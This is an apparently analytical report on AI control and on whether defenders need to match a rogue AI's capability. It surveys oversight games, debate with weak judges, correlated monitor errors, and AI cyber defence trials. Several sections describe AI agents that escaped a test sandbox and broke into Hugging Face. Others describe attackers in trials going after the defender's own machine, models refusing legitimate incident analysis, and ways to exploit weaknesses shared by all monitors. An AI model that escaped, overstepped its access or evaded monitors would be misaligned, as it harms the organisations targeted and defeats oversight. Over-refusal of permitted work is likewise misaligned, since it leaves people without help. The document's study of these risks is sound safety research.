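The researchers then compared these game ratings with each model's general Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until the model is capable enough to play at all, then rise with general ability, and level off once there is nothing left to learn. In the four games, most of the data either fell on the rising part or was flat.

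The table gives the guard's estimated chance of success when it is 400 general Elo points behind the attacker. At that gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | The guard's job | Estimated success | Who gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the one killer among them | 13.5% | Guard |
| Debate | A judge must pick the true side of an argument | 51.7% | Guard |
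| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% | Attacker |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% | Guard |

The judge won 51.7% of the debates, barely more than the half it would have won by tossing a coin. In Mafia, the guards outnumbered the attacker five to one and still had a low chance of winning. They could vote the attacker out at any time, but only if they knew who it was.

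These figures already assume that the guard gets help from a chain of overseers, in which a trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so the chances multiply. Suppose guards and attackers of equal general ability are evenly matched, and skill at the game rises one point for every point of general ability. Without a chain, a guard 400 points behind wins 9% of the time. With one intermediate model, each step has a gap of 200 points and a 24% chance of success, so the chance that both succeed is 0.24², or about 6%, which is worse than having no chain.

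If the game favours the guard by 400 points at equal general ability, a guard 400 points behind the attacker has an even chance of winning. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each step has a 76% chance of succeeding, and both succeed about 58% of the time. More generally, Engels and colleagues find that chains help when the task favours the guard, and that a single step is best when it favours the attacker. In three of their games, the best chain gets longer as the capability gap grows, but in Backdoor Code an intermediate step helps only over a limited range of gaps.

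The rating formula also implies that a guard rated equal to its attacker wins only 50% of the time. To win 99% of the time, the guard needs a lead of about 800 points at that particular game. Even that may not be enough if the contest keeps recurring and one loss is permanent, because a guard that wins 99% of the time has only an even chance of surviving 69 rounds. For high reliability, defenders therefore need either far more capability than the rogue AI or a job that strongly favours them. Weak defenders can still take the second option, which is why tasks like checking a proof are preferable to tasks like judging a stranger's intentions.

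A wider capability gap doesn't hurt the guard equally in every task, although the guard's overall chance of success generally fell as the attacker became stronger. In Debate and Wargames, attackers' ratings hardly changed with general ability, while guards' ratings rose. In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers won more often, mainly because more of their programs worked as planned. Once a program worked, a more capable attacker was no more likely to get it past the guard.

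### Debate with a weaker judge

Debate is meant to let a weaker judge use the capability of the strong AIs it oversees. Two strong AIs argue for opposite answers, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it, and the judge decides. Ideally, the judge can recognise a flaw once an AI points it out, even if the judge couldn't have found it alone.

Debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger one's answers in some pairs of models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In one pair, the stronger model solved 62.5% of the puzzles by itself and the judge solved 12.5%. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, compared with having the stronger model argue for its own answer with no reply. The gains were 14 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight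 to recognising right and wrong answers. Debate made no clear difference in the other two pairs.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to treat the criticism as another opinion instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible. The judge stays weak and does better because a strong critic exposes mistakes rather than hiding them.

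Debate may help people more than it helps weak AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but didn't improve when a single AI argued for one answer. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

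The same experiments tested panels of three to seven judges. The accuracy of groups of people who weighted their votes rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges. None of the panel methods significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges, even with more judges. When panels of similar AI judges discussed a case, outnumbered members gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. Adding copies of one judge could therefore make a panel worse at keeping a correct minority view.

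Changing the procedure can make up for some of the judge's weakness. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two strong advisers settle their differences step by step instead of trying to win. This beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did slightly worse than debate when the judges were stronger. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses debate to train a model and finds that an extra rebuttal brings a weakened judge's accuracy nearly up to the normal judge's. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals when they used debate only to judge finished answers, so the extra round may matter mainly in training. These gains are modest, were measured across capability gaps between existing models, and depend on the strong systems playing their assigned roles.

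### Shared mistakes

More overseers help only if they make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on another 1%, so some agreement means nothing. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

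(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Researchers measured how much AI models' mistakes overlap, using a score that is zero for unrelated models and one for models that always agree. The score also reflects which wrong answers the models prefer and how confident they are. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. In a separate test, AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy.

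*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of more than 350 models, reached the same conclusion. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

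Weaker models' errors can still overlap strongly, even if similarity rises with capability. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimating unfamiliar quantities. The errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.83, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, or between 0.6 and 0.7 by methods less sensitive to extreme values. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between three leading companies' models when they forecast events, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This difference may help explain why panels of people gained from voting when panels of AI judges didn't.

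Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, works out what such overlap does to a vote. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they carry as much information as this many independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions.

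Choosing defenders from different companies helps less than it seems it should. If two overseers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) read the verdicts of 15 models from the models' internal activity. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another way of reading the verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. To see how little mixing families helps, suppose two overseers each accept 20% of false claims. Both would accept 4% if their errors were independent, 9.8% with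 a correlation of 0.36, and 8.2% with a correlation of 0.26. Halving each overseer's error rate to 10% would help far more, cutting shared mistakes to about 4.2% even with the correlation still at 0.36. Better individual overseers are therefore worth more than different ones, which weakens the case for relying on many overseers.

How much correlated errors weaken a group of monitors depends on more than the average correlation. Ten monitors that each catch 30% of attacks would together catch about 97% if their errors were independent, but about 69% if their errors had Kohli's correlation of 0.39 and attacks varied smoothly from easy to hard to spot. A hundred would catch about 89%, so adding monitors would still help. If the monitors instead miss so much because the rogue AI can hide half its attacks from all of them, the correlation is almost the same, at 0.43, but no number of monitors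 can catch more than 50%. Defenders therefore need to know the share of attacks that all monitors miss to decide how many to buy. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* likewise finds that correlations between pairs of models understate how often all the models fail together, by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

All of this concerns honest mistakes, but some defenders might take the rogue AI's side. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a person who consults several AIs, each misaligned in a different way, can do nearly as well as with one aligned AI, provided the person's aims are close to a weighted mix of the AIs' aims, so that their biases cancel out. For example, a doctor might consult several AIs that each favour a different drug company. The result assumes that the AIs compete, so it gives no protection if they all have the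 same wrong aim, as copies of one misaligned model might, or if they make a deal with the rogue.

### Test opponents and real ones

The attackers in these games were ordinary models instructed to play a part. Engels and colleagues point out that inventing an escape plan in a story is very different from carrying one out, and that training models to be deceptive would make the test more realistic. In their experiments, the flaws hidden in programs were also simpler than real ones and often obvious to people. A rogue AI could practise against copies of its overseers for months, which none of these attackers did.

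A real adversary would also choose where to attack. Kohli's panel was wrong about 28% of the time on questions that the experimenter picked. An opponent that could identify the 51 questions that all nine judges got wrong, and asked only those, would beat the panel every time. Average error rates are therefore weak evidence of safety against an opponent that can search for shared weaknesses. But searching is risky for the attacker if failed attempts set off an alarm, and defenders can make it harder by keeping their monitors secret and limiting how often anyone can test them.

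In other ways, the games may be harder for the defender than real situations. A judge in a debate has to give a verdict, but the operator of a power station can reject any proposal that nobody understands. The guard in Backdoor Code sees one program and decides alone, whereas a company can run the program in isolation, ask the supplier for a simpler version or decline to use it.

The largest uncertainty is about capability gaps wider than researchers can now test. A 400-point difference on Chatbot Arena is a gap between two existing models, and it partly reflects which writing style people like. Experimenters also need to know the right answer to score a contest, so they can't easily test an overseer on something that only a much more capable AI understands. The fitted trends may continue past today's models, or an attacker may become capable enough to use methods that no current model has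 shown. Researchers can't tell from the data which is true until an attacker reaches that level.

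## What has happened when AI defended real systems against AI?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill escaped from the test environment to look for the answers, and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack a real company, whereas the attackers in the oversight experiments played roles researchers had assigned them. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intruders and to work out what they had done.

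### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, two models took part: GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out that month, and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The prototype carried out most of the intrusion. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents gained administrator-level control of one cluster of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

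According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to pick out real warnings from the daily noise in its security records, and several of these warnings together revealed the intruder. Hugging Face then had AI agents read the full record of the attack, which contained more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, identified the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours, when it would usually have taken days.

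The alarm came late, though. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts, and about two-thirds of the roughly 17,600 actions fell on the weekend of 11 and 12 July. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. If that means Monday or later, about 94% of the actions were already over, including those the agents took to escape from OpenAI. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious warnings reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that part of the delay was in getting the alarm to a person.

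OpenAI was slower still. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI shut down an internal service that the agents had taken over. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet the next day. OpenAI didn't notice anything suspicious again until 19 July, six days after the break-in ended. The two early alarms worked, but people misjudged how serious they were. A more capable monitor would have helped only if it had explained the danger better or had the authority to stop the tests itself.

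### A weaker investigator

Hugging Face had first tried stronger models for the analysis. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) reported that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. The company switched to GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. Hugging Face ran it on its own computers, which also kept the attack data inside the company.

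GLM-5.2 was almost certainly less capable than the models it was investigating. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 was among the open models that matched older closed systems. GPT-5.6 Sol was new in July, and the prototype was even more capable. AISI also cautioned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match more recent jumps, such as the one GPT-5.5 made. So GLM-5.2 was probably at least several months behind one attacker and further behind the other. However, AISI measured skill at attacking, and GLM-5.2 may have been closer to the two attackers at reading logs.

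The defender didn't need to match the attacker's capability in this investigation, because agents could divide 17,000 events among themselves and staff could check the resulting timeline against the original records. The intruder had also stopped acting, so a mistake in the analysis didn't give it a new opportunity to attack.

We can learn less from this case about stopping a rogue AI, because the agents were trying to get the answers to ExploitGym, the test they were taking, not to gain power or do damage. Most of their actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that whenever the agent sent the company's cloud service a destructive command, it used a setting that only simulates the result. An AI trying to survive could have spent the same weekend copying itself elsewhere or destroying the records that GLM-5.2 later read. The agents did leave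 decoys and spent part of the last day cleaning up, but enough of the record survived for the investigation.

### Safeguards that block defenders

Analysing an attack means giving a model the attacker's real commands and code. Commercial models have safeguards to stop people from using such material for hacking, and these couldn't distinguish an investigator from a criminal. The attacking agents didn't have this limit, because OpenAI was measuring what the models could do and had switched off the safeguards it uses in its public products.

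Refusals like these can make the capability gap wider than a comparison of the best models would suggest, because a company under attack can only use models that will do the work. Anthropic's models were unavailable to Hugging Face because their developer couldn't tell who was asking, not because they were too weak or because anyone thought they would side with the intruder.

The problem may get worse as developers guard against misuse. OpenAI reported that its later Astra model refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. These figures don't measure how often Astra refuses genuine defenders, but a company that has just discovered a break-in and starts pasting in attack code from a new account could easily look like a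 high-risk user.

Hugging Face advises other companies to choose a capable model that they can run themselves, and to test it before they need it. Running an open-weight model avoids the refusals, but attackers can download the same model and remove its safeguards, so it gives defenders no lead. It also takes hardware that many companies don't have. One commenter on Hugging Face's post asked whether a much smaller model would be enough for victims without racks of expensive chips, and another replied that four desktop AI computers could run GLM-5.2. AI developers could also verify defenders in advance and give them earlier or less restricted access.

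### Contests between equal models

Hugging Face investigated mostly after the event, so its experience can't show how well AI defends a system while another AI is attacking it. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested this in 23 contests on a commercial hacking platform. In each 15-minute contest, two teams received identical computers with security flaws. Each team had one AI agent to protect its own computer and another to break into its opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

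Each contest had two teams, so there were 46 attempts at defence and 46 at attack. Defenders fixed at least one flaw in 25 of their attempts (54.3%), while attackers got in 13 times (28.3%). A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and it appears to favour defence.

But fixing one flaw doesn't secure a computer that has several, and a defender can remove a flaw by breaking the program that contains it. Balassone and colleagues therefore also counted how often the defender fixed a flaw and kept every service running throughout the match, which happened in 11 matches (23.9%). The defender also kept the attacker out in only 7 matches (15.2%), and some of those attackers may have failed for other reasons. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%. Many defenders lost marks because they changed settings that were never vulnerable, such as those for remote login,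 and cut off a working service.

Balassone and colleagues present the result as evidence against the view that AI gives attackers the advantage. With so few contests, it is weak evidence for either side. The margin of error on the comparison with 23.9% runs from a 22-percentage-point lead for attackers to a 14-point lead for defenders. Defenders had an advantage because they started with full control of their computers, while attackers had only an address and little time for a multi-stage attack. But attackers lost nothing when an attempt failed. People also sometimes had to redirect the agents.

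Every agent used the same model, so these contests measure the offence-defence balance when both sides are equally capable. They don't show how much less capable than the attacker a defender can be and still succeed.

### A small defender against a strong attacker

A later trial did give the defender a weaker model. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attack four simulated networks. They ran each attack against no defender, against another copy of Opus 4.6, and against a small model called alias2-mini.

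When attacking eight networks, the small model alias2-mini captured none of the 164 targets, while Opus 4.6 captured 67. If defenders needed all the attacker's skills at the attacker's level, alias2-mini should have been useless as a defender. The table gives the results on the two simpler networks for the best arrangement, which let the defenders change settings on every machine.

| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
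|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, one hour | 6 of 6 targets lost | None lost | None lost |
| 30 machines, one hour | 20 of 30 targets lost | None lost | None lost |
| A company's network | 11 of 13 machines lost in 4 hours 11 minutes | 6 of 13 lost in 12 hours 9 minutes | 11 of 13 lost in 4 hours 45 minutes |
| Two linked organisations | All lost after about 48 hours in total | None of 15 lost in 6 hours 53 minutes | None of 15 lost in 4 hours 39 minutes |

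On the two simpler networks, a model that couldn't carry out the attack could still prevent it. Both models worked through a similar list of routine measures, such as restricting logins and closing connections, and the small one was often quicker. Neither had to work out what the attacker would do next.

Both models won on the 30-machine network by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable, which the trial didn't penalize. A company that did this to its own website would have stopped the attack but also shut down its business. In the contests between equal models, the defenders' success rate fell by more than half once they also had to keep a service working. A similar drop might have happened here if the trial had required working servers.

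On that network, the defenders' access mattered more than their number. When one defender was on a single machine, the attacker went around it and still captured 18 to 21 targets. Thirty defenders, one on each machine, stopped the attack completely, and so did a single defender with control of all thirty machines. With Opus 4.6 defending, the thirty defenders cost $63 and the single defender cost $1.31.

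The small model failed to defend the company network, which required more judgement. It noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6, and then ran 66 agents in parallel. The extra agents helped very little, because most worked on the wrong tasks and none replaced the stolen or easily guessed passwords that the attack depended on. After four hours, one agent changed a login setting on the defenders' own computer and permanently locked them all out. The attacker had taken over the main account server long before that.

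Opus 4.6 did better on the same network but also made a serious mistake. It changed the passwords for the company's accounts but left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there and read the new passwords in a record of the defender's commands. The defender still tripled the time the attack took, which could be enough for a human team to arrive and cut the connection. The attack on the undefended company had exploited only default and reused passwords, not software flaws, so even formally verified software would not have prevented it.

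Neither Opus 4.6 nor the smaller alias2-mini lost a machine when defending the two linked organisations. Opus 4.6 detected the attacker within 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. But alias2-mini put its blocking rules on its own computer, where they protected neither organisation, and watched a part of the network that the attacker never reached. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit alias2-mini's result mainly to strong passwords and limits on repeated logins that were already in place. The attacker also had less time than it had needed before. Its first attempt on the undefended network captured only 3 of 15 machines in 4 hours 10 minutes.

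So a small model matched a frontier model at routine hardening on simple networks, but not on a network where the defender had to choose the right action. Even the good results on the two more realistic networks came when defenders had administrators' passwords, a complete map and a 30-minute head start, which they may not have against a rogue AI. The small model might have done better with simpler instructions, since the ones it got were written for Opus 4.6. Each defender also had only one run on each of the realistic networks, so luck may have played a part.

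Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, built the agent software in both trials and makes alias2-mini, so it has an interest in the conclusion that companies should adopt AI defenders. In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) cites the trials to argue that AI agents should run security continuously, and says the small model contained a frontier-class attacker. He doesn't mention that the model contained nothing on the company network, though he and his colleagues reported that failure in detail in the original paper.

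The researchers also reported that attackers, once blocked, began attacking the equipment running the experiment, including the defender's own computer. The researchers had to add rules forbidding this. A rogue AI would not follow such rules and might start by disabling the defender.

### A harder network with nobody defending it

AI models have become much better at attacking networks since Opus 4.6. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder networks with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on computer security. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers didn't plant a way in.

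On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had taken over the network in every completed run without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped its last. The network's barriers stopped their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, every time, although it was one of that summer's best public models and had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in only five months earlier.

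Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes three test conditions that made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and no security team was watching. Switching off the safeguards is reasonable when the question is about rogue AI, since nobody could count on a rogue AI to refuse. The extra access makes the test weaker evidence about getting into such a network from outside. The lack of a security team matters most here, because the test showed that strong barriers alone weren't enough, but not whether an active defender could have stopped the models in time.

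Defenders may have had little time to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. If a run that fast had started when a security team left on Friday evening, the team could have lost the network before midnight. An AI defender would have to act on its own, or at least alert someone.

Another test of GPT-6 Astra gives defenders some reason for hope. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Those targets may simply have been harder than Zero Energy, so the model's scores for individual skills are more useful to a defender. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On challenges that test avoiding detection, it scored 52%, and the older model scored 51%. If attackers are getting better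 at breaking in faster than they are at hiding, monitoring could remain useful after the barriers have failed. A test like Zero Energy with defenders present would show whether it does.

### Why defenders can't use AI as attackers do

Defenders could respond to faster attacks by letting AI act without waiting for a person. The NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that they mostly can't do this yet. His September 2026 post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from a security researcher's remark that "all offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems".

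Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, sets out Chismon's reasons. An attacker's program either gets in or it doesn't, and AI agents work well with such a clear signal. A defender often can't tell whether an action has worked, since a quiet network may contain an intruder nobody has noticed. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, whereas a defender acts on systems that people are using. A bad repair can cut off a company's staff or stop its sales, so somebody has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. Chismon writes that a defensive blunder that takes down the computers may look much like an attack to a company's board.

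The trials support his view. Defenders in the 15-minute contests broke services that had been working, and alias2-mini locked itself out. Those mistakes did the experimenters no harm, but in a hospital they could have stopped treatment.

But human approval is slow. On 11 July, the busiest day of the Hugging Face break-in, the agents took 7,677 actions, or about one every 11 seconds. If a person needed five minutes to approve each defensive step, the agents would have taken about 27 actions during each wait. Most of the agents' actions failed, and one good defensive step can make thousands of attempts useless, but defenders have to choose that step before the attacker finds a way through.

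This difficulty is partly separate from whether defenders must match a rogue AI's capability. An AI defender as capable as its attacker could still have to wait for permission, because its owners are responsible for what it does. Greater capability would make mistakes rarer, and owners might then trust it to do more alone. But a defender might need to be considerably more reliable than a rogue AI before its owners let it act as freely. AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) adds that attackers can hijack popular AI agents used for defence and turn them against their users.

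Chismon suggests that defenders start by using AI for low-risk work, such as summarising reports of new threats for human analysts, and judge each further use by its reach, its impact, how critical the system is, how predictable the action is and whether people can reverse it. Blocking one unknown address for ten minutes would easily pass on those criteria, but replacing every password in a power company overnight would not. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to read logs would also pass, because reading a log doesn't change the system.

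AI can also look for weaknesses before anyone attacks. AISI spent two weeks using several frontier models to search a test version of its own research platform for configuration mistakes. They found several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users, and AISI fixed them. AISI had time to check each finding, and an error wouldn't have disrupted the live platform. The UK government plans similar work on a much larger scale. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon says that the problem of making such agents safe enough to act on their own is still unsolved, and that organisations should meanwhile keep improving their security in the traditional way.

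There is still little good evidence on how well AI defence works. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reviewed 99 sources in July, of which 17 concerned defence, and only two of those 17 were peer-reviewed. Siddik also treats the facts of the Hugging Face case as preliminary because they come from the companies involved. Neither the July case nor the trials show that AI defence can keep pace with AI attack on a real network.

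Defenders had not visibly lost by the autumn either. Martin reported in September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta had also gained access to real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by simple methods such as reusing exposed passwords. Ordinary precautions could have stopped many of those intrusions, regardless of which AI carried them out.

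## How far behind a rogue AI would trusted defenders be?

How much the matching premise matters depends on how far trusted defenders are behind the rogue AI. If the best one is a few weeks of progress behind, it probably meets all but the strictest version of the premise. If it is years behind, it will fail at most jobs, even those that don't require a defender to be nearly as capable as the rogue AI.

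The gap depends largely on where the rogue AI comes from. It could be a model that somebody downloaded or stole, a product many people already use, or a model that only one laboratory has.

### Turning index points into months

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. The previous high was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI, the record had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason before answering came out. At that rate, the five-point gap is about 4.3 months of progress.

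OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index before the end of November, so rivals didn't need four months to catch up.

The 14-point trend may also be too slow for late 2026. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, scores about 162.5 in Epoch's data. A rise from there to 174 in five months is about 28 points a year. The margin of error on Fable 5's score is about 3 points either way, which by itself allows anything from 20 to 35 points a year, and Epoch also rescales its scores over time. The faster rate is therefore only a rough guide, but at that rate each point represents half as many months.

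| Gap | At 14 points a year | At 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points: Fable 5.2's lead over the previous record | 4.3 months | 2.1 months |
| 8 points: average lag of the best open-weight models in early 2026 | 6.9 months | 3.4 months |
| 9 points: GLM-5.2's lag behind GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.7 months | 3.9 months |

The index doesn't measure ability in a conflict. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model that does well on benchmark questions may still be poor at deciding which of a company's servers to disconnect.

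How much a few points matter can also depend on the job. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161, eight points below GPT-6 Astra, and only Astra could take over AISI's hardest test network. But in the trials of AI defenders, a much weaker model protected two simple networks as well as a frontier model did.

### A downloaded or stolen model

Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and set it loose. A rogue AI made this way would usually be behind the frontier. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January, with an average gap of 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months, so converting between points and months can be off by about three months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reported that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

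The lag appears to be longer in hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

At Hugging Face, the defender used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which scores 152. That is nine points below GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker of the two closed models that attacked. If an open-weight model went rogue and the defenders used the best closed models, the defenders would have a lead of that size, provided their models didn't refuse the work.

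Developers can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so defenders might face many rogues of this kind, for years. Each would become less dangerous to the best defenders as frontier AI advanced, but it would remain just as dangerous to a water company that never updated its defences.

A stolen model is at first as capable as the original. If the thieves can't improve it, it falls behind newer models at the rate of progress. At 14 points a year, it would be 7 points behind after six months. But thieves who also know how the company trained the model can keep improving it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, warn that if a company soon trains an AI that can replace its best researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A stolen model that hadn't been released could be ahead of every defender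 outside the company that built it.

### A released frontier model

If a copy of a released frontier model goes rogue, defenders can use other copies of the same model, or rival models that are about as good. The gap in available capability is then close to zero, so even a strict requirement that defenders match the rogue AI's capability wouldn't rule out a defence.

The capability gap that matters, though, is between the rogue AI and the best *trusted* defender. If one copy of Fable 5.2 went rogue because of a flaw in its training, every other copy would have the same flaw. A rival company's model would be a safer choice, provided it didn't have a similar flaw. Commenters on *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* disagreed about whether it would. One expected that if developers failed to align their AIs, different AIs would "end up misaligned for the same reason". Another thought AIs from the same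 company would have similar values, but those from different companies would differ a lot.

Neither offered evidence. Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, but two models can give the same wrong answer to a science question without sharing an aim. For a rogue of this kind, the objection to AI defenders therefore depends almost entirely on whether people can trust the rogue's peers.

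### An unreleased model inside a laboratory

The gap can be widest when the rogue AI is a model that its developer hasn't released, like the prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody else has a system as capable, and even the developer may not have one it trusts.

If capability rises by v points a year and the best trusted defender is L years behind, the gap is roughly

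gap = v × L

Suppose a laboratory tests each new model for three months before releasing it, and outsiders trust the model as soon as it comes out. The defenders are then three months behind, which is 3.5 points if models improve by 14 points a year and 7 points if they improve by 28. If outsiders also need a year's experience with a released model before they trust it, the defenders are 15 months behind, and the gaps grow to 17.5 and 35 points. Most of the gap in this example comes from the year it takes outsiders to trust the model.

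The laboratory's one large advantage is that the model is still running on its computers. Staff can limit what the model can reach, record everything it does and switch it off. These measures need much less capability than tracking down copies across the internet. So trusted defenders are furthest behind at the stage when containment should be easiest. Even so, OpenAI's agents got out.

Defenders outside a company can't prepare for a model they don't know exists. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require every frontier company to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. These evaluators wouldn't make any defender more capable, but they could tell defenders elsewhere how far behind they are.

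### If AI speeds up AI research

By the same formula, if AI begins to improve itself quickly, a fixed lag in months becomes a larger gap in capability. If AI improves by 14 points a year, trusted defenders who are four months behind have a gap of about 5 points. At ten times that rate, the gap is about 47 points, which is more than the difference between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The lag in months could also grow, since the laboratory with the best AI researchers would have help that nobody else did.

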